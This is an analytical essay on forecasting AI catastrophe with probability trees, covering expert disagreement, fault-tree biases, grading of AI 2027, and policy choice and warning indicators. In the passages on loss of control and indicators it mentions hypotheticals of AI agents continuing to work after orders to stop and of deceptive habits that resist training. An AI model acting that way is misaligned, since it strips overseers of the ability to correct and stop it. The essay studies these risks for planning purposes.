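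The question about safety researchers widens the gap because only the worried group would change its forecast based on the answer. Among questions running to 2030, it was the most informative for that group but uninformative for the median sceptic. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Each group apparently trusted people like themselves to notice good evidence, so a node about expert opinion may only shift the disagreement to which experts to trust.

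Rapid economic growth divided people differently, splitting both groups. Ten participants thought it would mean a higher risk, eight a lower one, and four saw no difference. Some took growth as a sign that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was close. A tree with a growth node therefore needs another node for why the economy is growing.

The study has several weaknesses that make it hard to conclude that near-term events can't settle much. It never asked what people would think if several surprising things happened together. Its conditional forecasts were also unstable. When the worried group had ten minutes to estimate the chance of existential catastrophe if AI killed people in two separate, escalating events, their median was 37%. When the researchers asked for an hour's thought, it was 17%. Members of this group also often expected new AI policies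 to change their estimates very little, but three of them lowered their estimates during the project because governments had begun to pay attention.

The researchers also calculated how much one group would learn from a question if the other group were right about the chance of a yes. On the METR question, the sceptics would learn about 120 times as much, at the median, as they expected, which makes questions like it good to bet on.

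### Closer over a thousand years

The two groups' forecasts of 40% and 30% for the next thousand years covered both a longer horizon and a wider set of bad outcomes. Breaking the forecasts down by period helps separate the effects of these two differences.

| When one of the wider set of outcomes happens | Worried group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
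| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

For existential catastrophe by 2100, the worried group's figure was about 170 times the sceptics'. For the wider set of outcomes by the same date, it was less than five times the sceptics', so the choice of outcomes accounts for most of the change in the ratio. In percentage points, the gap grows from 20 to 27 with the wider outcomes and shrinks, to 10, only with the longer horizon. Anyone who reports that two people have "moved closer" should say whether they mean the ratio or the gap in percentage points.

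The sceptics expected AI progress to continue. Their median probability that AI would outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90%, against 88% for the worried group. But they gave a 20% chance that such AI would exist by then without being widely deployed, while the worried group gave 4%. The sceptics also expected the last few human tasks, particularly physical work, to take a long time to automate. A tree with a single node for "powerful AI by 2100" would make the groups appear to agree, so it should have separate nodes for when powerful AI is built, when people deploy it widely, and when it no longer depends on them.

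### When the trees have different nodes

Two people who build their trees separately will rarely have the same nodes. They can still compare the trees without merging them, as long as each can answer the other's questions.

1. Agree on one endpoint, one date and one sheet of starting conditions. Write down both totals.
2. Explain the other person's tree until its owner accepts the explanation, including whether it lists steps to catastrophe or steps to survival.
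3. List the nodes from both trees as questions. Treat two as the same only if the same events would settle both.
4. Answer every question on the list. Each person says how likely a yes is, and what the risk would be after a yes and after a no. The two risks, weighted by their probabilities, must average to that person's total.
5. For each question, put the other person's probability of a yes into your own figures and see how far your total moves. Then go back to your own probability and borrow the other person's two risks instead.
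6. Draw a small common tree from the two or three questions that move the totals most, with a branch for everything else.

Suppose an official's tree turns on whether governments sign a treaty, and an engineer's turns on whether anyone finds a reliable way to make AI systems do what people intend. After the fourth step, they have these figures (all invented):

| | Official | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
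| Probability of a treaty | 25% | 25% |
| Risk with a treaty, and without | 4%, 20% | 2%, 6% |
| Probability of a reliable method | 40% | 80% |
| Risk with a reliable method, and without | 4%, 24% | 1%, 21% |
| Total | 16% | 5% |

They give the treaty the same probability, so swapping those figures changes neither total. If the official adopts the engineer's 80% for a reliable method, her total falls from 16% to 8%. If the engineer adopts her 40%, his rises from 5% to 13%. Their main crux is therefore the question about a reliable method, which her tree didn't contain. If they had compared only their answers about the treaty, they would have seen her 20% and his 6% for a world without one, and might have argued about diplomacy instead.

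The common tree should start with the treaty, because a treaty could give researchers time to find the method. The official might say that a treaty would raise the chance of finding it from a third to 60%. If her other figures stayed the same, that would reduce the risk only from about 17% to 12%, but she had said a treaty would reduce it from 20% to 4%. She must think a treaty also helps in some other way, and the engineer can ask her how.

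## Testing a tree for missing branches and against events

Even if the official and the engineer settled every disagreement, their tree could still lack a branch for what eventually happens. Nuclear engineers can usually specify in advance how their equipment might fail, but Jackson and colleagues point out that this isn't true of the most advanced AI systems. A builder should therefore expect gaps in her first draft. She can look for them straight away, and check her existing branches against events as they unfold.

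### What the mechanics didn't miss

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested whether people notice when part of a fault tree is missing. They showed experienced mechanics a tree whose top event was a car failing to start. It had seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and all other problems. The mechanics imagined 100 cases in which a car won't start and divided them among the branches. A second group of mechanics did the same with a tree that lacked three of the branches.

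The second group should have added all the missing branches' cases to "all other problems," but it added only about half as many. College students added even fewer. Since the cases had to add up to 100, the rest went to the branches still on the page, making them look more likely than they were. Similarly, a reader who sees a tree with branches only for hostile AI and coups may overestimate both and underestimate gradual disempowerment, even if she has read about it.

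Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may struggle to think of causes that aren't in front of them (availability). They may think that a missing cause fits under one of the remaining branches (ambiguity), for example by counting a broken alternator as a battery problem. Or they may trust that whoever drew the tree included everything important (credibility). To tell these explanations apart, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and observed people listing causes on their own.

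The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the problem is availability, people should list their own routes to catastrophe before they see the tree. If it is ambiguity, the branches need better definitions, and some of the apparent error may just be people sorting routes into branches in reasonable ways. If it is credibility, the builder should tell readers that the tree is unfinished.

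A builder can run the same experiment on her own panel. Suppose half the panel assumes that a catastrophe has happened and divides 100 such cases into 50 for hostile AI, 20 for a coup, 20 for gradual disempowerment and 10 for anything else (all invented numbers). The other half does the same with a tree that omits gradual disempowerment. If they fully allowed for the omission, they would put 30 cases under "anything else". If they put only 15 there, they have allowed for just 5 of the 20 missing cases, and the builder has reason to think that the first half's 10 was too low as well. The test can only use branches she already knows about, and people may be even worse at allowing for ones nobody has thought of.

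### One branch drawn as two

Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people gave a problem more weight when the tree split it into two branches. Adding detail beneath the existing branches had only a small effect.

This matters for AI because a builder usually knows more about the catastrophes she fears than about the ways things could turn out well. Suppose a panel gives "a small group seizes power" a 10% chance. Another panel, shown three branches instead, gives 6% to a head of state, 5% to a company and 4% to military officers. The three branches don't overlap and cover the same cases as the single branch, but they add up to 15%. If the builder splits every catastrophe like this but leaves "no catastrophe" as a single branch, the layout alone could raise the estimate of total risk. Splitting only the "no catastrophe" branch could lower it.

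The higher number can be the right one. A reader commenting on the essay *Burdensome Details* suggests that the forecasters in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment might have learned something from the mention of Poland. The second panel could likewise have learned something from the mention of officers, if nobody on the first panel had considered them. The builder can check by asking the first panel which groups they had considered. If they had considered all three, the extra five points probably come from the splitting.

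### Three ways to search for gaps

The easiest check is to add a "something else" branch at every node, not just at the root. People should estimate the probability of this branch before they see the named ones, and give examples of what it might include. The builder can also ask them to imagine that it is 2035 and events have followed a path that is not in the tree, then write a paragraph about how that happened.

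Independent teams are a better check, because their overlap gives a rough idea of how much both have missed. Ecologists use the same arithmetic to count fish in a lake. Suppose one team lists 12 routes to permanent disempowerment and another lists 10, with six in common. The second team has found half of the first team's routes. If it has also found half of all the routes there are, the total is 20. Together the teams have listed 16, so about four are missing:

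Estimated total = (12 × 10) / 6 = 20

This estimate is probably too low because both teams will find the famous routes and miss the obscure ones. The problem is worse if they have read the same books, so it makes sense to recruit one team from outside AI research. The formula also doesn't estimate how probable the missing routes are.

The last check is to ask one group for the probability of a merged branch and another for the probabilities of its parts, as in the seizure-of-power example. The groups should be separate because someone who answers both versions will usually make the numbers agree. The builder should run this check on safe outcomes as well as catastrophic ones, and report both totals if they differ.

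### Grading *AI 2027*

A tree can also be tested against events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared their team's AI 2027 scenario with what had happened in 2025 (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026). For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. Averaged by category, progress was roughly 65% of the predicted pace. They judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on schedule.

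| Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|
| By mid-2025, the best AI system scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| By the end of 2025, the leading company's annualised revenue is $18 billion | About $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| In June 2025, the leading company is worth $500 billion | OpenAI reached this by October 2025 |
| The leading American company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its American rivals | 0 to 2 months |
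| AI agents for everyday errands struggle to win many users | Correct |

Some of the grades depend on judgement. One of the lowest was for how much AI speeds up software research, mostly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had since lowered their estimate of how large the speed-up was in early 2025. AI Futures Project told a reader that the grade was arguably unfairly harsh, because AI did improve during the year, but from a lower starting point. The length of coding tasks that AI can complete grew at 104% of the pace implied by the team's model, but at only 66% of the pace shown in an erroneous graph they had published.

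In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that period would fall 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and research staff, the team moved it to mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%, with 75% as the main figure. This doesn't show that AI sped up between the two gradings, because the August grading dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where progress had been particularly slow. The method of averaging matters just as much. In February, the average over all 15 predictions was already 75%, but seven of them were about computing power, and Lifland and Kokotajlo didn't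 want one subject to dominate.

A single pace also can't account for an event that never happened. In the scenario's mid-2026 section, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power. Lifland and colleagues think they would have heard if this had happened, and call the section more of a miss. They also doubt that leading American companies have reached the level of security the scenario describes. These misses matter more to a tree than a late benchmark score does, because the October 2027 vote depends on how far behind China is and what it has stolen.

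### Who does the grading

The *AI 2027* team graded its own predictions, chose the metrics and decided what to drop. The team was open about all of this and published its spreadsheet of predictions in February, but outsiders might have made different choices. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent institutions test influential models of AI progress and systematically compare their predictions with events.

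Outsiders have informally checked AI 2027 against events. *Agents lag behind AI 2027′s schedule* (2025) reaches the verdict in its title as of mid-July 2025, three and a half months after the scenario appeared. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), another reader's check after six months, cites a computer-use score above the scenario's projection for August. But the score dates from 3 October, involved ten attempts, and is comparable with the projection only if two benchmarks are interchangeable, as the writer argues. To be gradable, a prediction therefore needs to specify the version of the test, the number of attempts and the date.

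*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades another well-known essay, which predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. Of eight major predictions, the grader considers three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that open-source models would fade, and the grader thinks this error has neglected implications for the essay's argument about geopolitics. The scorecard also lists what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to change the criteria later.

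### Why a good start says little about the ending

The predictions graded so far in *AI 2027* all come before the events that decide whether people survive. A reader commenting on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes seriously wrong.

The builder and her colleague from the last section both gave a 60% chance that AI would automate most AI research. If it does, they score equally well, but her risk of catastrophe would then be 14% and his 8.8%. The event tests the one important node on which they agreed. They would still disagree about whether developers will lose control and whether seized power will last, and even a perfect record of forecasting the speed of AI progress wouldn't show who is right about either.

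Even a forecast about technology can fail because of one bad input. Another commenter quotes a retrospective on Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra was fairly close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the retrospective puts the true figure at 200%. A grader who weighted every input equally would have called the model mostly right. It is better to weight each node by how much it changes the total and to publish each node's grade separately.

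Early events can be informative about later branches if both depend on the same cause. The builder earlier thought that AI systems were equally likely to be easy or hard to correct, which gave a 14.5% chance of irreversible loss of control after automation. Suppose developers try to train a deceptive habit out of a current system and fail. If she thinks this failure had a 60% chance of happening if systems are hard to correct and a 20% chance if they are easy, the probability that they are hard rises from 50% to 75%. The chance of irreversible loss of control after automation then rises to 21%. All these figures are invented. It therefore makes sense to include near-term tests that are informative about later branches, not only those that are easiest to score.

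### What has resolved from the 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by mid-2025. The clearest finding about AI in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* is that both groups underestimated it. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
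|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Each of the four results favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. The results aren't independent, because the same improvements in language models probably produced all of them, so we can't multiply the factors to get about 65 to 1. The true combined factor may not be much larger than the factor for a single result.

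The forecasters were also too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of hydrogen from renewable electricity in 2024 was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups' forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air were at least 30 times too high.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than members of the public, but individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it didn't clearly beat the trend rule. A builder who estimates a near-term branch should therefore write down the forecast based on the trend alone and give a reason for any departure from it.

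The institute found that the correlations between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including extinction, were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This undermines the argument that the sceptics deserve more trust because they forecast well, as well as the argument that the worried experts do because they were less wrong about AI. A modest relationship is still possible, since there were only 38 questions and many had nothing to do with AI.

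For questions beyond 2030, the tournament rewarded people for predicting other participants' answers, a method called reciprocal scoring. Hadshar reports that people who did this well gave lower risks, which also seems to favour the sceptics. The median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the best fifth of the superforecasters, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. For the experts, the figures were 0.24% and 3%, but the best fifth was only five people. Predicting other people's opinions also differs from predicting events. The superforecasters' advantage came from knowing what other superforecasters thought, perhaps because many of them had spent years talking to one another.

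The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. The institute also announced a longitudinal panel of experts who forecast AI progress. Researchers can use such a panel to check whether people who underestimated one year's progress adjust their forecasts for the next.

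Sarma and colleagues cite surveys taken a year apart in which experts' median date for machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047. A change that large in one year is a reason to record when each estimate in a tree was made, and to doubt that the latest one is final.

### Does scenario planning improve judgement?

Frith and Tapinos found that the literature rarely demonstrates the method's effectiveness, but a few controlled studies exist. Paul Schoemaker's *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993) reports experiments in which business students gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with scenarios. This is an improvement if their ranges had been too narrow, as people's ranges usually are. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf's *Cognitive Benefits of Scenario Planning* (2013) found that the method made management students less sensitive to how a problem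 was worded and improved their decisions by the study's own measure.

Experienced planners may respond differently. In field experiments published in 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues found that using several scenarios didn't reliably make transport planners less confident. The planners' opinion of an investment tended to rise or fall with how well it did in the scenario they had just studied, though they also came to prefer more flexible investments.

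None of these experiments was about AI catastrophe or tested a tree with probabilities on its branches. Together they suggest that scenarios can change people's judgements but don't always reduce overconfidence. The order of the scenarios might also matter, if the last one people read influences them most.

Anyone who runs an exercise can collect better evidence with little extra work. Before and after the session, participants estimate 20 quantities that will be known within a year, such as a company's revenue, giving for each a range they are 90% sure contains the answer. If about 12 of the early ranges and 17 of the later ones contain the answer, participants have become better calibrated. A control group that spends the same time reading ordinary reports would show whether the scenarios caused the improvement.

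### Scenarios that change what happens

Sarma and colleagues list "reflexivity", the tendency of forecasts to shape what they predict, as a limitation of current methods. After reading a scenario about a stolen AI model, a company might improve its security and prevent the theft, while a government that reads a scenario about a race might start one.

Scenario writers reach people who could act on their scenarios. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. Testimony doesn't prove that anyone has changed a decision, but if Congress later slows AI development, it will be hard to tell whether the dates in *AI 2027* were wrong or people had heeded the warning.

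A partial solution is to publish separate probabilities for what happens if people react and if they don't. Suppose a builder gives a catastrophe a 20% chance if governments do nothing and a 4% chance if they intervene, and thinks the two cases are equally likely. Her overall forecast is 12%. If governments intervene, graders should judge her on the 4%, and they will never be able to test the 20% fairly. If she had published only the 20%, readers might take a safe outcome as evidence that she had exaggerated.

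Lifland and colleagues adopted a version of this in August 2026. They now forecast when AI will reach each milestone if development proceeds as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. They acknowledge that their earlier forecasts were unclear about this and that some of them had made different assumptions. Under the new wording, government action alone can't make the forecasts wrong, but a serious slowdown would make them impossible to score. A tree still needs an estimate of how likely that slowdown is.

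### A checklist for judging a finished tree

- Could two strangers agree on whether each endpoint had happened, and does it mean the same thing on every branch?
- Do the starting conditions have a date, and has anything important changed since?
- Does every node have a branch for "something else", and has an independent team looked for what belongs there?
- Do the totals change much when different people estimate merged and split versions of the same branch?
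- Did people estimate each probability on the assumption that everything earlier on the path had happened?
- Which node moves the total most, and has any event tested it yet?
- If someone has graded the tree, who was it, and which predictions did they leave out?
- Do the probabilities allow for people reading the tree and acting on it?
- Has the builder written down what would change her mind, and by how much?

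## Using the tree to choose policies and warning signs

An official who hears that a catastrophe has an 8.8% chance still doesn't know whether any particular policy would make it less likely. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason governments have made little use of forecasts. To compare policies, the builder has to estimate the tree's branch probabilities again for each policy.

### One policy, branch by branch

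Suppose a government is considering merging its country's most advanced AI work into a single state-supervised project. The table applies this policy to the worked example, whose total risk is 8.8%. As before, all figures are invented.

| Branch | Competing companies | Single project | Effect of the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates most AI research | 0.6 | 0.6 | None |
| Developers lose control | 0.2 | 0.1 | Helps, because the project has no domestic rival to outrun |
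| The loss is irreversible | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| A small group seizes power | 0.1 | 0.2 | Harms, because whoever commands the project commands all the leading systems |
| The group's power lasts | 0.5 | 0.5 | None |
| Another AI route, without automation | 0.01 | 0.01 | None |

The chance of permanent disempowerment falls from 6% to 3%, but the chance of entrenched power rises from 2.4% to 5.4%. The total stays at 8.8%. An analyst whose tree had no branch for entrenched power would have seen only the first change and recommended the project.

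There is some support for both changes. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* reports that Kokotajlo asked an audience of about 100 people, some 40% of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it automated its own research. The typical answer was three months, with the company giving up one of them for safety. A show of hands is weak evidence, but it suggests why ending the domestic race might help. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, which Rodriguez and Cox summarise, Kokotajlo said a state project worries him because superintelligence would be useful in any political struggle, whereas a president can't easily use nuclear weapons to become a dictator at home.

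Because the totals are equal, the choice depends on which catastrophe the government considers worse and whether it can improve the policy. The project reduces the total risk if the chance of a seizure of power stays below 20%. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends preparing response plans for internal power grabs and having a separate team estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage of development. If such measures kept the chance of a seizure at 15%, the total would fall to about 7.5%. But the measures would do little if the people responsible for them answered to the people seizing power.

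The builder can also try the policy on someone else's scenarios, such as the five from the Centre for Future Generations. In "Plateau", the project has little racing to prevent. In "Big AI", it stops a few companies from dominating but gives their power to the government. In "Arms Race", the US and China already compete through state-backed projects, so merging American companies would leave the more dangerous race untouched.

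### Three rules that choose three policies

A policy can be the best choice in one scenario and the worst in another. Suppose a minister thinks there is a 30% chance that advanced AI systems will be hard to correct and a 70% chance that they will be easy to correct. If they are hard to correct, the main danger is a race. If they are easy to correct, they will obey, and the main danger is the person giving the orders. The minister has three options, with these invented risks of catastrophe:

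| Policy | Hard to correct | Easy to correct | Expected risk | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing companies | 30% | 2% | **10.4%** | 30% | 12 points |
| Single state project | 18% | 16% | 16.6% | **18%** | 14 points |
| Several companies under state inspection | 22% | 8% | 12.2% | 22% | **6 points** |

Choosing by expected value, which weights each risk by the probability of its scenario, favours leaving the companies to compete. Choosing by worst case, which compares only the highest figure in each row, favours the state project. Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best available policy in the same scenario. If systems prove easy to correct, for example, the state project has a regret of 14 points (16 minus 2). Choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret favours inspection.

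Each rule has a weakness. Expected value depends on a probability that nobody can check. In this example, competition has the highest expected value if the chance that systems are hard to correct is below 43%, inspection does between 43% and 67%, and the state project does above 67%. The worst-case rule selects the state project even if that chance is one in a thousand.

A policy's regret depends on which other policies are on the list. Suppose someone adds an international pause, with a 5% risk if systems are hard to correct and 10% if they are easy. The pause has the smallest maximum regret, at 8 points, but adding it raises inspection's maximum regret to 17 points, while the state project's stays at 14. If the pause proves politically impossible but the minister keeps it as a benchmark, the state project ranks above inspection. The list should therefore include only policies that somebody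 could carry out.

It makes sense to show the minister all three results. If they agree, nobody has to settle the argument about probabilities first. If not, the minister can at least see whether the choice depends on a belief about AI or on an attitude to risk.

### Preparing capabilities instead of ranking risks

Planners can also ask what a government would need to be able to do in many different crises. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues for this approach because preparing for the most likely crisis can fail even when planners identify the right type of crisis. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the country's preparations didn't account for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19.

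Their August 2026 paper covers four classes of threat: power concentration, loss of control, AI-enabled biological attacks, and AI-enabled cyber attacks. To avoid collecting many versions of one story, they choose three yes-or-no questions for each class and look for a scenario that fits each of the eight combinations of answers. If several fit, they use the most severe.

| Class | First question | Second question | Third question |
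|---|---|---|---|
| Power concentration | Does anyone intend the outcome? | Is the actor authorised to use AI for this purpose? | Does the AI take the decisive action without human approval? |
| Loss of control | Do only a few people have access to the AI capability? | Is the harm tangible? | Has AI started to improve itself? |

The questions about power concentration are useful for a tree because they cover cases that don't look like a coup. An authorised official could concentrate power without meaning to, for instance by letting AI systems make decisions that used to need several departments' consent.

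In this method, a capability pairs an action with a target, such as "cut off" with "deployed systems". The team judged whether each capability was needed in a scenario, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They also rated its effectiveness and side effects on three-point scales. They then applied five decision rules. One, "no-regret", counts the scenarios in which a capability helps without severe side effects, so it differs from the regret rule above. Another counts only capabilities that change the outcome of the crisis.

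So far, the team has rated 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice, and treats the results as tentative. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under nearly every rule. But under the rule that requires a capability to change the outcome, mobilising institutions qualified in only 4% of scenarios, while containing deployed systems qualified in 32%, the highest share.

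Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if this agreement between rules holds up in a larger study, governments could act before settling their attitude to risk. But the rules agree partly because of how they are defined. Four of the five require a capability to be at least partly effective, and differ in their other conditions, such as limited side effects or the lack of any substitute. The fifth requires greater effectiveness.

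The results for loss of control are more worrying. In some of those scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential, so a government with 11 of them might still fail. Governments also seemed less able to improvise a response to loss of control or power concentration than to a biological or cyber attack.

The method has particular difficulty with entrenched power, because raters assume the government is acting in good faith when they decide at what point it would use a capability. In a power grab, the government may be the culprit, and a capability such as cutting off rivals' AI systems could then help the people seizing power. The builder should therefore ask who would hold each capability on each branch and who could stop them from using it.

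### Turning a node into an indicator

Mengesha and colleagues list what a government should be able to do but deliberately don't specify when it should start preparing. To decide when, the builder needs indicators, which are observable events or measurements that show which branch the world is taking. Each indicator needs a threshold, a source, someone responsible for acting on it, and an agreed response. The examples below are for a country that has set up the single project.

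| Node | Indicator and threshold | Source | Who acts | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI automates most AI research | AI does more than half of the project's research tasks for three months | Project records, checked by an outside auditor | National AI safety institute | Re-estimate all later branches within a month and test the shutdown procedures |
| Developers lose control | An AI agent keeps working for an hour after an order to stop | Incident report from outside investigators | Safety regulator | Suspend the system until the investigators can explain the failure |
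| A small group seizes power | The project's head changes a model's instructions without the required second signature | A log that the project can't edit | Parliamentary committee | Freeze the project's computing until the committee approves the change |

The body responsible must be independent of anyone whose misconduct the indicator might reveal. If the project's head controlled the log in the last row, it would be useless for detecting the head's own misconduct, which is its purpose.

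An indicator also has to give enough warning. If a government needs 18 months to pass a law and train inspectors, but the indicator usually appears six months before the event, the government should either choose an earlier sign or pass the law now and have it take effect when the indicator appears.

False alarms limit how drastic the response can be. Say there is a 2% chance that developers will lose control this year. The indicator would catch 90% of such cases but would also go off in 10% of years when nothing was wrong. After an alarm, the chance of a real loss of control is only about 16%:

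(0.02 × 0.90) / (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.10) = 0.155

A temporary suspension may be a reasonable response at 16%, but bombing a data centre probably isn't. A second, independent alarm could justify stronger action.

### RAND's triggers and its warning about tripwires

Sarma and colleagues advise officials to use forecasts to structure scenarios instead of building a plan around one date. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, and they recommend preparing for the arrival of artificial general intelligence the same way. This is good advice for deciding which scenarios to prepare for, but it doesn't help a minister choose between a state project and competing companies, because each is better in a different plausible scenario.

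The report proposes two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume slow progress: AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, or AI has "substantially automated" more than 50% of AI research. Applying the second trigger requires defining what the 50% is a percentage of, as on the sheet of starting conditions.

Sarma and colleagues value indicators mainly as a shared basis for regular assessment, and don't want either trigger to set off an automatic response. This is because AI systems have passed professional examinations and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Officials also disagree about what a threshold means once AI has crossed it.

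That caution makes delay easier. If crossing a threshold leads only to a meeting, a government under pressure from industry can keep holding meetings instead of acting. A compromise is to make the first response automatic but mild, such as an inspection, and to require any official who cancels it to explain why in public.

According to the report, the timing of a response should also depend on the problem it addresses. Security measures should follow demonstrations of what AI can do, while help for workers can wait for measured effects on jobs, provided the government has set up the programmes in advance.

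The report's table of indicators covers reasoning, automation of research, economic effects, spending on computing, and capabilities that matter for national security. It doesn't cover who controls AI or whether anyone could remove them, so someone using the table to watch for entrenched power would have to add indicators for both.

The report discloses that three language models, GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, did the primary drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. This is in tension with its recommendation that forecasters be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, since those organisations include the models' makers. The report's advice may still be right, but claims that readers can trace to a source deserve more weight than its unsupported judgements.

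### Working back from an acceptable future

The policies so far respond to catastrophes already on the tree. The builder can look for others by backcasting, which means starting from an acceptable future and working back to a decision somebody can make now. When she reads the chain forwards, she should consider how everyone who would lose from it might resist.

A group can do this for several futures at once. Partnership on AI's *Steering AI’s Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* (2026) announced a workshop in Washington for 29 and 30 July, with leaders from unions, industry and civil society. Participants were to imagine living in two versions of 2030, one with slow AI progress and one with fast, and work back to what they would need to start in 2026. An action needed in both versions is worth taking before anyone knows how fast AI will progress.

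### *AI 2040: Plan A*

The most detailed example for AI catastrophe is *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, published in July 2026. The team presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. It aims to delay superintelligence until 2040 and has four principles: buy time, make AI research public, spread AI widely, and keep progress reversible.

The story is partly backcasting, but it also runs forwards under a special rule. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the United States makes only good choices, while every other country follows its own interests and cheats when cheating benefits it. The table combines this account with the dates in a summary by ITmedia (2026).

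| Date | Step | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | The US and China stop developing new models but keep using existing ones | A US president acts in time, and China accepts because it is losing the race |
| By 2030 | Most countries join, and AI chips go into data centres that both sides can inspect | Inspectors can find nearly all the chips |
| 2030–2035 | Both countries raise a shared limit on AI until it reaches the level of top human experts | Secure data centres can contain systems of that level, even if their goals are wrong |
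| 2035–2039 | The limit stays in place while people and AI systems work on alignment | The deal survives, and the research succeeds |
| From 2040 | AI systems take control of the armed forces, and superintelligence follows | People can tell that the systems are really aligned |

Astral Codex Ten reports that the team expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. The team thinks that if China hid the rest, China would need more than a decade to build an AI that could give it a decisive advantage. This is one reason the plan doesn't call for a 50-year pause. Another is that agreements break down, as the nuclear deal with Iran did after barely two years.

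The inspection technology would take one or two years to develop, so a president who waited until 2029 to order it would be late. A government can use backcasting in this way to decide what to do now. It can pay for the technology today, whether or not it ever signs the deal.

Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the chance of "total catastrophe" at about 15% even if the plan happens. If the chance of catastrophe without the plan were 50% (an invented figure), these estimates would imply an overall risk of 43% to 48%. A reader who looked only at the 15% would think the world much safer than the team does.

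Qubit reports that the team also gives a 10% to 30% chance that misaligned AI will cause human extinction. The 15% is for "total catastrophe", which may include outcomes other than extinction, so comparing the two figures may be misleading, and would make Plan A look almost useless.

### What critics say about Plan A

Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that Plan A could make one branch more dangerous, because the world builds huge amounts of computing power during the pause. If the deal then collapses, companies and governments can use it all to race to superintelligence. Kokotajlo accepts that they might have 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before. He proposes destroying the new data centres. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes kill switches controlled by the rival country.

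Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of catastrophe is 50% without a deal, 10% if a deal holds, and 70% if it collapses after years of building. The deal then lowers the overall risk only if its chance of collapsing is below two-thirds. If working kill switches would bring the risk after a collapse back down to 50%, the deal lowers the overall risk unless collapse is certain. The tree therefore needs a node for whether a country would let its rival destroy its data centres during a crisis.

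*Additional research for Plan A*, a list of open questions from the team, suggests another solution, limiting computing power instead of algorithms. But one reader of the AI Futures Project announcement fears that researchers will discover an algorithm efficient enough to run a dangerous AI on modest hardware, and wants to restrict what they publish. A reply points out that if only the two governments knew of such an algorithm, each could use it in secret. The team also describes a longer pause, Plan S, and concedes it might be better than Plan A.

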